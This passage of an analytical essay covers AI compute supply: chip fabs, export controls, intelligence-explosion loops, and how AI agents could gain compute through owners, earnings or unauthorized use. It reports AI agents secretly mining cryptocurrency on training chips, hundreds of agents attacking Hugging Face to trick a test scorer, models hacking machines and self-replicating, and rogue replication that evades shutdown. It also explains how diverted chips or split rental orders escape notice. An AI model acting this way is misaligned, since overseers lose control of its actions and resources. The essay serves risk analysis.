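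TSMC benefits when customers believe in a shortage, and customers who fear one have a reason to order more than they need. Wei acknowledged the risk of over-ordering, saying that he believes each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Still, TSMC raised its 2026 budget above its earlier range of $52 to $56 billion, which suggests that it believes the demand is real.

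Leading-edge fabs also take the longest to expand, partly because of the machines they use. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By October it described equipment supply as tight, which matched ASML's account.

These growth rates look far too low to explain why the world's AI compute has more than tripled each year. TSMC told investors in October that its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 per cent a year. The rest of the growth in AI compute came from better chips and from wafers that used to go to other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 66 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Switching all of TSMC's other production to this category would give a one-time increase of only about half.

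Electricity may soon become the tighter limit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the world's data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. AI data centres probably drew about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the industry sells 40 million more H100 equivalents in 2026, all as efficient as the GB200, they will need about 43 gigawatts more at full power. AI would then draw more than half of the power forecast for all data centres in 2030, and if its draw tripled again, it would far exceed the forecast. Either the forecast is much too low or electricity supply will slow the growth of compute.

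### Why money alone does not buy a place

When memory ran short, its price more than quadrupled, so the richest buyers could get more by paying more. TSMC, by contrast, plans to raise prices for 3-nanometre wafers by up to 15 per cent in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode. Wei said that customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold increase and that he doesn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC therefore rations much of its capacity through long relationships and joint planning, so a newcomer with a lot of cash can't simply outbid Nvidia.

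Switching to another manufacturer is also slow. A chip designer has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for the manufacturer to prepare capacity, which Wei said takes about five years.

The other option is to build a fab, as SpaceX and Tesla plan to do with Terafab, about 70 miles from Houston. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) describes a site with 3,000 employees and 100 million square feet of manufacturing space that would make, package and test chips under one roof. The first phase costs slightly more than TSMC's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. The total could reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*.

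According to Terafab's website, SpaceX and Tesla are expected to need more than a terawatt of compute, about 50 times what all AI data centres drew at the end of 2025. If Wei's five-year timeline also applies to Terafab, it won't produce advanced chips in volume before 2031. By October 2026, TSMC was in talks about working with Terafab and insisted on running any resulting fab. SpaceX and Tesla are together worth more than $3 trillion, so they probably don't lack money.

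### How export controls decide who gets capacity

Governments can restrict who buys chips and chipmaking equipment, regardless of price or supplier relationships. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them to China, although it has changed the limits several times. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019.

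Export controls on chips take effect faster than controls on chipmaking equipment. Blocking chip imports affects a country's data centres within months and the training of its models within a year or two. Blocking an EUV machine has no effect until the fab that needed it would have opened, so it may take five years to affect AI models. But equipment controls are much harder to get around. Smugglers can hide a few hundred chips in a shipment, whereas an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular maintenance by its maker's engineers.

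Without EUV, a fab can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older machines, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. If a fab with older machines gets 20 working dies from a wafer instead of 40, and each die does a third as much work, it needs six times as many wafers for the same compute. Cheap electricity would offset only a little of this, because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute.

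China had not replaced American chips by 2025. The OECD reports an estimate that Nvidia had 54 per cent of China's market for AI accelerators that year and Huawei 28 per cent. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, since the chips never enter China.

Whether controls decide a contest therefore depends mostly on how long it lasts. If it ends by 2028, today's chips and the fabs already under construction will supply nearly all the hardware, and only controls on chips can make much difference. If it lasts until the late 2030s, Chinese companies may have built their own EUV machines. Equipment controls matter most if the contest ends between those dates, because by then an existing fab would have produced millions of chips with the machines it was denied.

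Export law does little to an ownerless agent, which has no way to buy a shipment of chips in the first place.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

AI systems might eventually speed up this supply chain. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops in which AI does work that leads to more or better AI systems, which then do more of the same work. It measures progress in effective compute, raw compute multiplied by software efficiency.

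| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Better chips | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months, to change production and make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
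| More chips | All labour in mines, fabs and their suppliers | Years, to build fabs | 80% | About 100,000-fold, and a billion times more with all the Sun's energy |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. It also leaves out regulation and conflict, which could stop any of the loops.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Forethought cites an estimate that doubling the effort put into AI software gives 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and its labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. If each doubling of effort gives *r* doublings of output, the time *T* that each doubling of output takes changes as follows:

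$$T_{n+1}=T_n\times 2^{-(r-1)/r}$$

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes less than a third as long as the first. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer, and the eleventh takes almost six times as long. The estimated range includes both cases, so the evidence doesn't show whether better software alone would lead to an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow progress further.

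The loop with the longest delay is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything that robots and fabs require, twice as many robots can build twice as much, or more if the robots have also improved. Forethought thinks that scarce raw materials could weaken this effect but notes that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 90 per cent when all three loops run together.

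Forethought thinks progress could in theory reach 100 times its recent speed, with effective compute doubling about once a day. It offers this as an upper limit and says only that very fast progress seems plausible.

The loops would benefit different countries and companies. An intelligence explosion from software alone would most likely begin in the United States and give great power to whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms. If it also needed better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power, because they own the supply chain. An explosion that needed more factories as well would spread power across many more companies and might favour China and the Gulf states, which Forethought credits with strong industry and more permissive regulation.

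Forethought's delay of "many months" for better chips and TSMC's five to seven years cover different things. Most of TSMC's period goes into developing a process and preparing to make it in volume. TSMC expects its next process, A14, to go from trial production in 2027 to volume production in 2028, which is closer to Forethought's figure. AI researchers could shorten the development work, but somebody would still have to install machines and run test wafers. In a contest of two or three years, new software would therefore matter far more than new fabs, and the parties would mostly use hardware that companies had already ordered.

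### When AI systems could do without people

The last of these loops requires AI systems that can make their own hardware. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone for this ability. Such a population would consist of AI systems, chips, power plants, factories and robots that together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

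A self-sufficient AI population would have to repair its power supply and buildings just to keep running. It could make some extra copies of itself by using its existing chips more efficiently, but to grow further it would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build power stations. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. An AI system that still needs people to repair its hardware has a strong reason to keep them alive and cooperative.

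Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also defines three milestones on the way to AI systems that do all the work in an industry. AI reaches adequacy when some production would continue without any humans. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow production more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would increase production. Today's chip industry is below adequacy because its machines would stop without people.

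In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of coming true within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

One of Lee's arguments is that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of the lost workers knew things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and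 error.

TSMC's experience supports Lee's view that the knowledge is hard to transfer. The company already knew the process and had its own engineers helping, yet it needed more than four years to reproduce it in Arizona. Some of that time went into construction and permits, however, and the case is weak evidence of how quickly an AI system could learn after watching every machine for years.

Lee also argues that present humanoid robots are much worse than people at handling objects and cost too much to repair. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their intelligence, which is improving quickly.

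Their disagreement depends partly on how many robots the industry would need. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, the kind of trend Cotra describes. They will have made about 10 million after ten years. Reaching 100 million takes more than 13 years and a billion almost 17, so if the industry needs as many robots as Lee mentions, even Cotra's growth rate leads to his timetable. If robots broke down so often that each lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working after ten years instead of 10 million.

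Cotra and Lee both think that AI systems could depend on fewer people long before they needed none. Cotra suggests that an AI population might need only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that something like this could happen a decade or more before AI systems could do without people, but thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because people do small, awkward jobs in mines, crawl spaces and telephone networks all over the world.

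The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI system could survive for a long time without a chip factory. He imagines that everyone dies and leaves behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. With each additional chip and panel the robots salvage, the AI can run another copy of itself. Solar panels can last 30 years, chips reportedly last for decades, and homes and data centres contain a great many of both.

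Byrnes thinks the growing population would eventually make its own chips with simpler methods. One option is electron-beam lithography, which draws very fine patterns with machines that are much easier to build than ASML's. It is too slow for ordinary mass production, but an AI system with no deadline could build millions of the machines.

Power grids would fail within days or weeks of losing their operators. The AI could avoid this problem by using solar panels, but it would have to wire them up separately from the grid and add batteries.

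The assumption that one chip is enough matters more. Kimi K2.6, the model from the memory calculations, needs 500 GB for its weights, so it takes at least seven H100s, and operators normally install them in groups of eight. A group of eight draws about 11.6 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel averages roughly 70 watts over day and night, so running one group continuously takes about 165 panels. That makes Byrnes's start much slower, but robots able to do this work could still find the panels. His argument shows that an AI system might not need a working chip industry on the day it loses human help, but it would still need capable robots, and Lee's doubts apply to those as well.

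### The replacement equation

Next year's stock of chips is this year's stock, minus the chips that fail, plus the new ones:

$$S_{t+1}=S_t(1-f)+P_t$$

Here *S* is the number of working chips, *f* is the share that fails each year and *P* is the number that the owner makes or buys. For a competitor cut off from factories, *P* is zero. If the world total grows by a factor of *G* each year, the competitor's share of it after *t* years is

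$$\text{share}_t=\text{share}_0\left(\frac{1-f}{G}\right)^t$$

The table below shows how long a competitor that starts with 10 per cent of the world's chips takes to fall to 5 per cent and then to 1 per cent. An annual failure rate of 30 per cent means an average chip life of a little under three years, which is at the short end of the usual estimates for AI hardware. At 2 per cent, the average chip would last about 50 years.

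| Chips that fail each year | World total stays constant | World total grows 30% a year | World total grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years, then 114 years | 2.5 years, then 8.1 years | 7 months, then 23 months |
| 10% | 6.6 years, then 22 years | 1.9 years, then 6.3 years | 6 months, then 21 months |
| 30% | 1.9 years, then 6.5 years | 1.1 years, then 3.7 years | 5 months, then 18 months |

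All times are measured from the day of the cut-off. If the world total keeps growing at its recent rate, the failure rate hardly matters, because other people's new chips shrink the competitor's share much faster than its own chips break. If the world total stays constant, however, the failure rate almost entirely determines how fast that share falls. An analyst who expects rapid growth should therefore put more effort into forecasting factory output than into estimating how long chips last.

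To keep its share of the world total, a competitor must obtain *S*(*G* − 1 + *f*) new chips a year, where *S* is its current stock, *G* is the factor by which the world total grows each year, and *f* is the fraction of its chips that fail each year. The earlier hoarder with 1.6 million H100 equivalents needs 3.7 million more in the first year to match growth, and a failure rate of 10 per cent adds only 160,000 to that. If the world total is constant, it needs only the 160,000.

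Building a fab after the cut-off would come too late in most of these cases. Suppose a competitor with 10 per cent of the world's chips loses 10 per cent of its own stock each year and can copy an existing fab in two years. If the world total keeps growing at its recent rate, the competitor's share will be 0.7 per cent when the fab opens. If it has to develop its own process over five years while the world total grows by 30 per cent a year, its share will be 1.6 per cent. A state that expects to lose access to foreign chips therefore has to start building years beforehand.

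The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is a simplification. Real machines often fail early or after long use, and an owner can keep some running with parts from broken ones.

If every factory stopped at once, as in Byrnes's scenario, no competitor would lose share to new production, but everyone's stock would shrink as chips failed. A million chips would fall to about 545,000 after 30 years if 2 per cent failed each year, and to about 42,000 if 10 per cent did. A competitor could then gain share by maintaining its chips better. If two competitors started with equal stocks, one that lost 2 per cent a year would have more than twice as many working chips after ten years as one that lost 10 per cent.

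## Checking how an AI system could come to hold these resources

To keep its share of the world's chips, a competitor has to keep getting more of them. An AI system could do that in three ways: an owner could give it machines to use, it could earn money and rent them, or it could use them without permission. For each one, an analyst should estimate how many chips the system could get that way and find out who could stop it.

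### Being given machines by an owner

Nearly all the compute that AI agents use today comes from an owner who wants the work done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some daily bills had reached $23,000 by November.

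After the price rise of early 2026, renting an H100 costs roughly $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day. If the whole $23,000 paid for hardware, one researcher's agents would be using about 380 H100s around the clock. The real number is probably lower, because OpenAI's prices also cover other costs and profit.

An AI system can use chips without deciding who gets them. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once to help the agent.

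Small decisions can still change how a lot of hardware is used. OpenAI's agents increasingly monitor training runs, and by November they succeeded at 79 per cent of these monitoring tasks. Suppose an agent monitors 50 runs of 1,000 chips each and is allowed to stop any run that seems to have failed. If it stops ten, it frees 10,000 chips for other work without owning or renting any of them. An analyst should therefore find out what agents can start and stop without approval.

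The owner can also take these resources back. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so the company restricted it to more secure machines. In the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, an increase equal to about 85 per cent of what the Astra-class models lost. People made the decision, and nothing suggests that the models competed for the chips.

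This route could give the agents as much compute as their owner has, which for OpenAI was about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The agents keep it only until the owner decides to switch them off. That check weakens as the owner comes to depend on them, because every pause then does the owner more harm.

### Earning money and renting machines

An agent that could pay its own bills would not need an owner's permission to keep running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for breaking even as

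$$\mathbb{E}[R]\geq C$$

where the left side is the revenue the agent can expect over a given period and *C* is its total cost over the same period. That cost includes running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work.

Agents have earned only small sums so far. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also mention that MiniMax advertises a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. The agent's earnings would just about have covered that, but not the roughly $3,360 a week it costs to rent eight H100s for a model of Kimi K2.6's size.

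Other attempts did worse. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. The company Andon Labs put another agent in charge of a San Francisco shop. The agent ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

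On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. If each attempt costs $20 and a finished job pays $500, an agent with that success rate loses an average of $7.50 per attempt. It breaks even at 4 per cent and makes $30 per attempt at 10 per cent, so a modest improvement could make the work profitable. These results are from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer models may already do better.

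But competition would limit the profit. If an agent runs on an openly available model, its customers can rent the same model for little more than the cost of the compute. The agent has to find work where customers will pay extra, or turn to crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue may drift towards illegal work because it pays better.

Even a profitable agent can lose its server or its account. Qu and colleagues argue that a population of such agents lasts only if it sets up new copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose each copy earns $528 a day and spends $480 of it renting eight H100s. If starting a new copy requires a week's rent in advance, a copy needs 70 days to save the money. The population then grows only if the average copy survives for more than 70 days, so it would shrink if hosting companies found and closed these accounts within a month.

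Identity checks are another obstacle, because banks and many online services ask customers to identify themselves and an agent has no legal identity. But a cryptocurrency wallet requires only a secret key, and some AI services and cloud companies accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues conclude that platforms and governments can make self-funding agents rarer but cannot rule them out. This seems right for an agent that needs one server, but an agent that needs thousands has a much harder problem because a larger fleet costs so much more.

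### What 10,000 H100s would cost

Renting 10,000 H100 equivalents for a year (87.6 million chip-hours) costs about $219 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI for Colossus 1 gives a rough upper bound of $500 million a year for the same number of chips, if the contract's full price covered only that site.

To earn $219 million, an agent would need about 21,000 blogs that each made $200 a week, all competing for the same readers. Fraud operates on a larger scale. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for losses to business email scams in 2023. The $219 million rent is about 7.5 per cent of that, so criminals could steal enough to cover it, but banks and police would have a reason to look for whoever was spending the money.

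The agent would also have to spend the money without anyone asking who it was. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and a supplier would want to know who was renting that many, particularly while compute is short and suppliers can choose their customers. Splitting the order among hundreds of small accounts would avoid the scrutiny a large contract gets, but each account would be another chance for someone to notice the agent. Buying the chips at $20,000 each would cost about $200 million, and the agent would then need a building with at least 14.5 megawatts of power.

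This fleet would give the agent about 0.06 per cent of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025. If the world total triples in 2026, that share will fall to about 0.02 per cent. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year for two years, the agent would need 109,000 H100 equivalents and about $2.4 billion a year to keep its original share.

### Using machines without permission

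An agent that cannot get compute from an owner or a market might take someone else's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

The clearest case of an AI system using resources it was not assigned comes from the training of ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic came from the agent. It had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been prompted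 to do so and its tasks did not require it.

The paper does not report how much compute the agent diverted or where any proceeds went. It therefore shows that an agent can use its owner's chips for a purpose nobody chose, but not that the agent wanted money or could have spent it. The team responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

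A larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on difficult cybersecurity problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a channel they had improvised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

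OpenAI had given these agents their compute, but nobody had told them to use it to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute". The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It then shut down the service that ran software for its training until it could add restrictions. It also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had led the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

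In both cases the agents misused machines they had been allowed to use, which is easier than taking over new ones and harder to detect from outside. Suppose an agent diverts 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000. At $60 a day each, they are worth about $2.2 million a year. If the cluster's total use normally varies by 3 per cent from day to day, the owner will not notice the missing 1 per cent in the totals and would have to check what each job is doing.

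Spreading to other people's machines is a separate ability, and it has improved quickly. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a test machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model attempting the copy | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
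|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied an open model from the Qwen family, because they had no access to their own weights. A small Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself in 33 per cent of runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. In one trial, it started a chain of three successive copies on machines in different countries. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

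GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. The test machines were easy targets with no defences, and the researchers had told the models to attack them. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions, but give little evidence of whether they would try it unasked or how long a copy would survive. A real population of copies would also run short of computers to spread to, because most poorly protected computers have no AI chip with enough memory.

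### How large an ownerless population could become

People suggested that AI agents might support themselves with their own earnings before any agent could do so. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the idea to July 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed studying whether agents could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. In METR's outline, an agent would first make money, perhaps through freelance work or cybercrime, and then use it to buy more computing power. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate threat.

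The size of such a population depends on how many chips it can hold. If the 10,000 H100 equivalents were GB200s, they would fill about 55 racks. Each rack could run about 850 copies of Kimi K2.6 at a useful speed with 128,000-token contexts, for a total of about 47,000 copies. The same compute would do much less work if it were scattered over small servers, each with its own set of weights.

The tests by Air and colleagues suggest that copying is no longer the main obstacle, but there is still little evidence that agents can earn a steady income. The world's stock of chips has also grown so fast that 10,000 H100s, which were about 0.15 per cent of all those sold by the end of 2024, will be less than 0.02 per cent by the end of 2026.

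The companies' safety rules have moved in the other direction. Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and the 2026 version of the policy no longer lists it among those triggers. OpenAI has moved autonomous replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

One reason to expect ownerless agents to stay marginal is that governments and companies could shut them out of most of the chip supply. A few large companies own most of the hardware and know who rents it. Stricter checks on sales would cover a growing share of all chips as new ones replace old ones. A larger number of agents would also leave more traces and be easier to find.

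The opposing argument is that nobody tracks every chip. Many AI chips and gaming processors are in private hands, and a population of AI agents split into hundreds of separate groups could survive even if police found most of the groups. Small models make this easier because they need less hardware. Puri found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, and that nearly all the harmful campaigns he simulated could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2017, exceeded his highest estimate of the hardware needed for any campaign. Ten of them sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total. Puri studied people misusing small models, but an ownerless agent would need no more hardware to do the same work.

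Both arguments can be right, since keeping agents from getting many chips is much easier than keeping them from getting any. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agents that outlives its original task with nobody overseeing it, and places this at the limit of what the organisations deploying agents can control. Such a population could do real harm through fraud or hacking, but it would be a weak competitor for compute because companies can run the same small models on thousands of times as many chips.

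### Which resources each route can reach

| Route | Compute | Memory | Data | Chip manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given by an owner | Up to the owner's whole fleet | Comes with the chips | Whatever private data the owner lets it use | Only by influencing what the owner orders or builds |
| Earned and rented | A few servers now, more if income grows | Comes with the servers | Public text, datasets for sale and other models' answers | None |
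| Used without permission | Poorly watched machines, until someone notices | Comes with the machines | Copies of whatever it can read | None beyond copies of designs |

Data is the only one of the four resources that an agent could keep after losing access. An owner that cuts off an agent gets the chips back at once, but cannot take back a dataset the agent has already copied to another machine. The agent would still need a training cluster to use the data.

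Chip manufacturing is out of reach for an agent without an owner, because even a stolen chip design is useless unless a manufacturer agrees to produce it. An AI system working for a chip company or a state could have much more influence, for example by designing processors, planning a new factory or advising on which customers to serve first. It would still depend on people to approve the spending and, for now, to run the machines.

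## Predicting what scarcity does when AI systems trade and multiply

When a running copy of an AI system earns more than its hardware costs, its owner has a reason to start another. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences of this for "uploads", computer models of particular people's brains that think and work as those people do. His argument has five steps.

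1. An upload who works as a contract lawyer earns more than the least she would accept, even after repaying a loan for a second computer brain.
2. A lender therefore pays for a copy of her, which can start work at once because it already has her training.
3. The copies face the same choice, so copying continues as long as pay stays above that minimum.
4. More lawyers compete for the same work, and pay falls to about the lowest amount that any such upload will accept. By then, many of the lawyers are copies of that one upload.
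5. Uploads who accept a hard life multiply and the others don't, so the minimum itself falls. It stops at subsistence, where a poorer copy would be too unproductive to pay its own way.

An AI agent needs no leisure or comfort, so from the start the minimum it must earn is the cost of its hardware and power. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson adds to this each copy's share of the training cost and whatever extra it takes to get two trained workers to compete for the same type of job.

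Suppose an agent runs on eight H100s that together cost $20 an hour, and training it for a speciality costs $10 million. If 1,000 copies each work 5,000 hours, training adds $2 an hour and the price of the work falls towards $22. If there is only enough work for ten copies at the same hours, training adds $200 an hour, so rarely needed skills stay expensive.

### What the copying argument assumes

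Hanson assumes that copying is cheap and legal, that lenders can enforce their loans, and that so many uploads are willing to copy themselves that they can't agree to keep pay high. These conditions roughly hold for an openly available model, which anyone with a server can run, but not for a model whose weights one company keeps secret. That company can limit the number of copies so that it can charge well above cost, at least until a rival offers something as good. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their numbers for the same reason.

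He also assumes that factories can build hardware as fast as people will pay for it, which chip factories currently can't do. Suppose there are only 1,000 servers, each able to run one copy, and the thousandth most valuable job pays $60 an hour. If power costs $2 an hour, server owners can charge up to $58 an hour. The copies still earn only enough to cover their hardware and power, but the hardware now costs more to rent, and its owners collect the increase.

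People who live on wages would do badly in Hanson's scenario. He expects total wealth to rise, however, so people who own shares in the new economy could become richer. Using a later growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he finds that machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, but can eventually lower them by taking over most jobs. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI adds that technical progress could keep wages up for a while, but expects land and energy to become the main limits in the long run because investment can't create more of them.

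### How a small growth advantage compounds

Hanson expects selection to favour the lineages of uploads that earn the highest long-term return and spend it on more copies. Uploads who copy themselves just because they like company would become numerous for a while and then run out of money.

Suppose one lineage's hardware grows faster than everyone else's by a constant rate *a*. If its share of all hardware is *s*, then

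$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,e^{at}$$

A lineage that starts with 1 per cent of the hardware has one unit for every 99 that others have. To reach half, it must make this ratio 99 times larger. With an advantage of 0.5 a year, that takes ln 99 divided by 0.5, or about nine years.

| Growth advantage a year | Growth relative to the others each year | Time from 1% to half | Share after three years |
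|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 46 years | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 9.2 years | 4.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.72 times | 4.6 years | 17% |
| 2.0 | 7.39 times | 2.3 years | 80% |

An advantage of 0.5 is large but not unheard of. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world total tripled, which is an advantage of a little over 0.4. But that growth depended on investors, who can change their minds, and one year's lead is weak evidence about the next eight.

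Under the formula, a lineage can grow faster than another without being more useful to people. If two lineages produce equally well, the one that puts more of its output into new machines grows faster, and people get less from it.

### A market in which machines make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices would stop such a lineage from taking over. In their model economy, hardware *H* and electricity *E* together produce an output *F(H, E)*, which can become either new hardware or goods that people consume. The supply of electricity is fixed, and doubling both inputs would double output. Because each round of production uses up the hardware, people can consume only *F(H, E)* − *H* without shrinking the hardware stock.

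For a numerical example, suppose that output is 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*) and there are 100 units of electricity.

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The efficient number is 100 machines. With more machines, each gets less electricity, and the extra output doesn't cover the cost of replacing them.

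Each firm owns one machine and decides how much electricity to buy for it, so people can always switch a machine off. But the machine's software controls how the output is divided. Software with the parameter *h* first makes up to *h* new machines, then puts any remaining output into consumption goods. It also installs an exact copy of itself on each new machine.

In the efficient economy, *h* is 1. A firm in the example buys a machine for $1 and a unit of electricity for $1. It gets back a new machine worth $1 and goods worth $1, so it breaks even.

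Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with an *h* of 1.1, so that each makes 1.1 machines and only 0.9 units of goods. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if a few altered machines can't outgrow the normal ones, which each make exactly one replacement.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose nobody will pay anything for a machine with an *h* above 1. A firm that ran the altered machine would sell $0.90 of goods, get nothing for the new machines and pay $1 for electricity. It would lose 10 cents, so it leaves the machine off and the altered software dies out. This result depends on the zero price as well as on buyers' ability to read the software. If altered machines also sold for $1, firms would break even by running them, and the altered software would spread.

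If buyers can't read the software at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The altered machines then multiply 10 per cent faster than the others in each round. At that rate, they would grow from 1 per cent to half of all machines in 48 rounds.

The only stable outcome in that case is the last row of the table. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to make one replacement, so no machine can multiply faster than the others. Machines and electricity are both worth nothing, and people consume nothing.

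### Why slightly imperfect inspection is not enough

The most important result covers the cases in between. Before buying a machine, buyers see a count of the machines its maker produced, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. A normal maker produces one machine, so a count above 1 + *a* proves that the maker produced more than one.

Suppose buyers destroy every machine with such a reading. An altered machine then multiplies each round by

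$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

where *G(x)* is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. When *h* is exactly 1, the result is 1. A slight increase in *h* raises the number of offspring in proportion, but hardly changes the chance of detection, because errors close to the maximum are very rare. The result therefore rises above 1 for some small alteration, however accurate the readings are.

For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 and larger errors are steadily less likely. If software makes 5 per cent too many machines, buyers detect it 12.5 per cent of the time, so it shrinks by about 8 per cent a round. If it makes 1 per cent too many, buyers detect it only 0.5 per cent of the time, and it grows by about 0.5 per cent a round.

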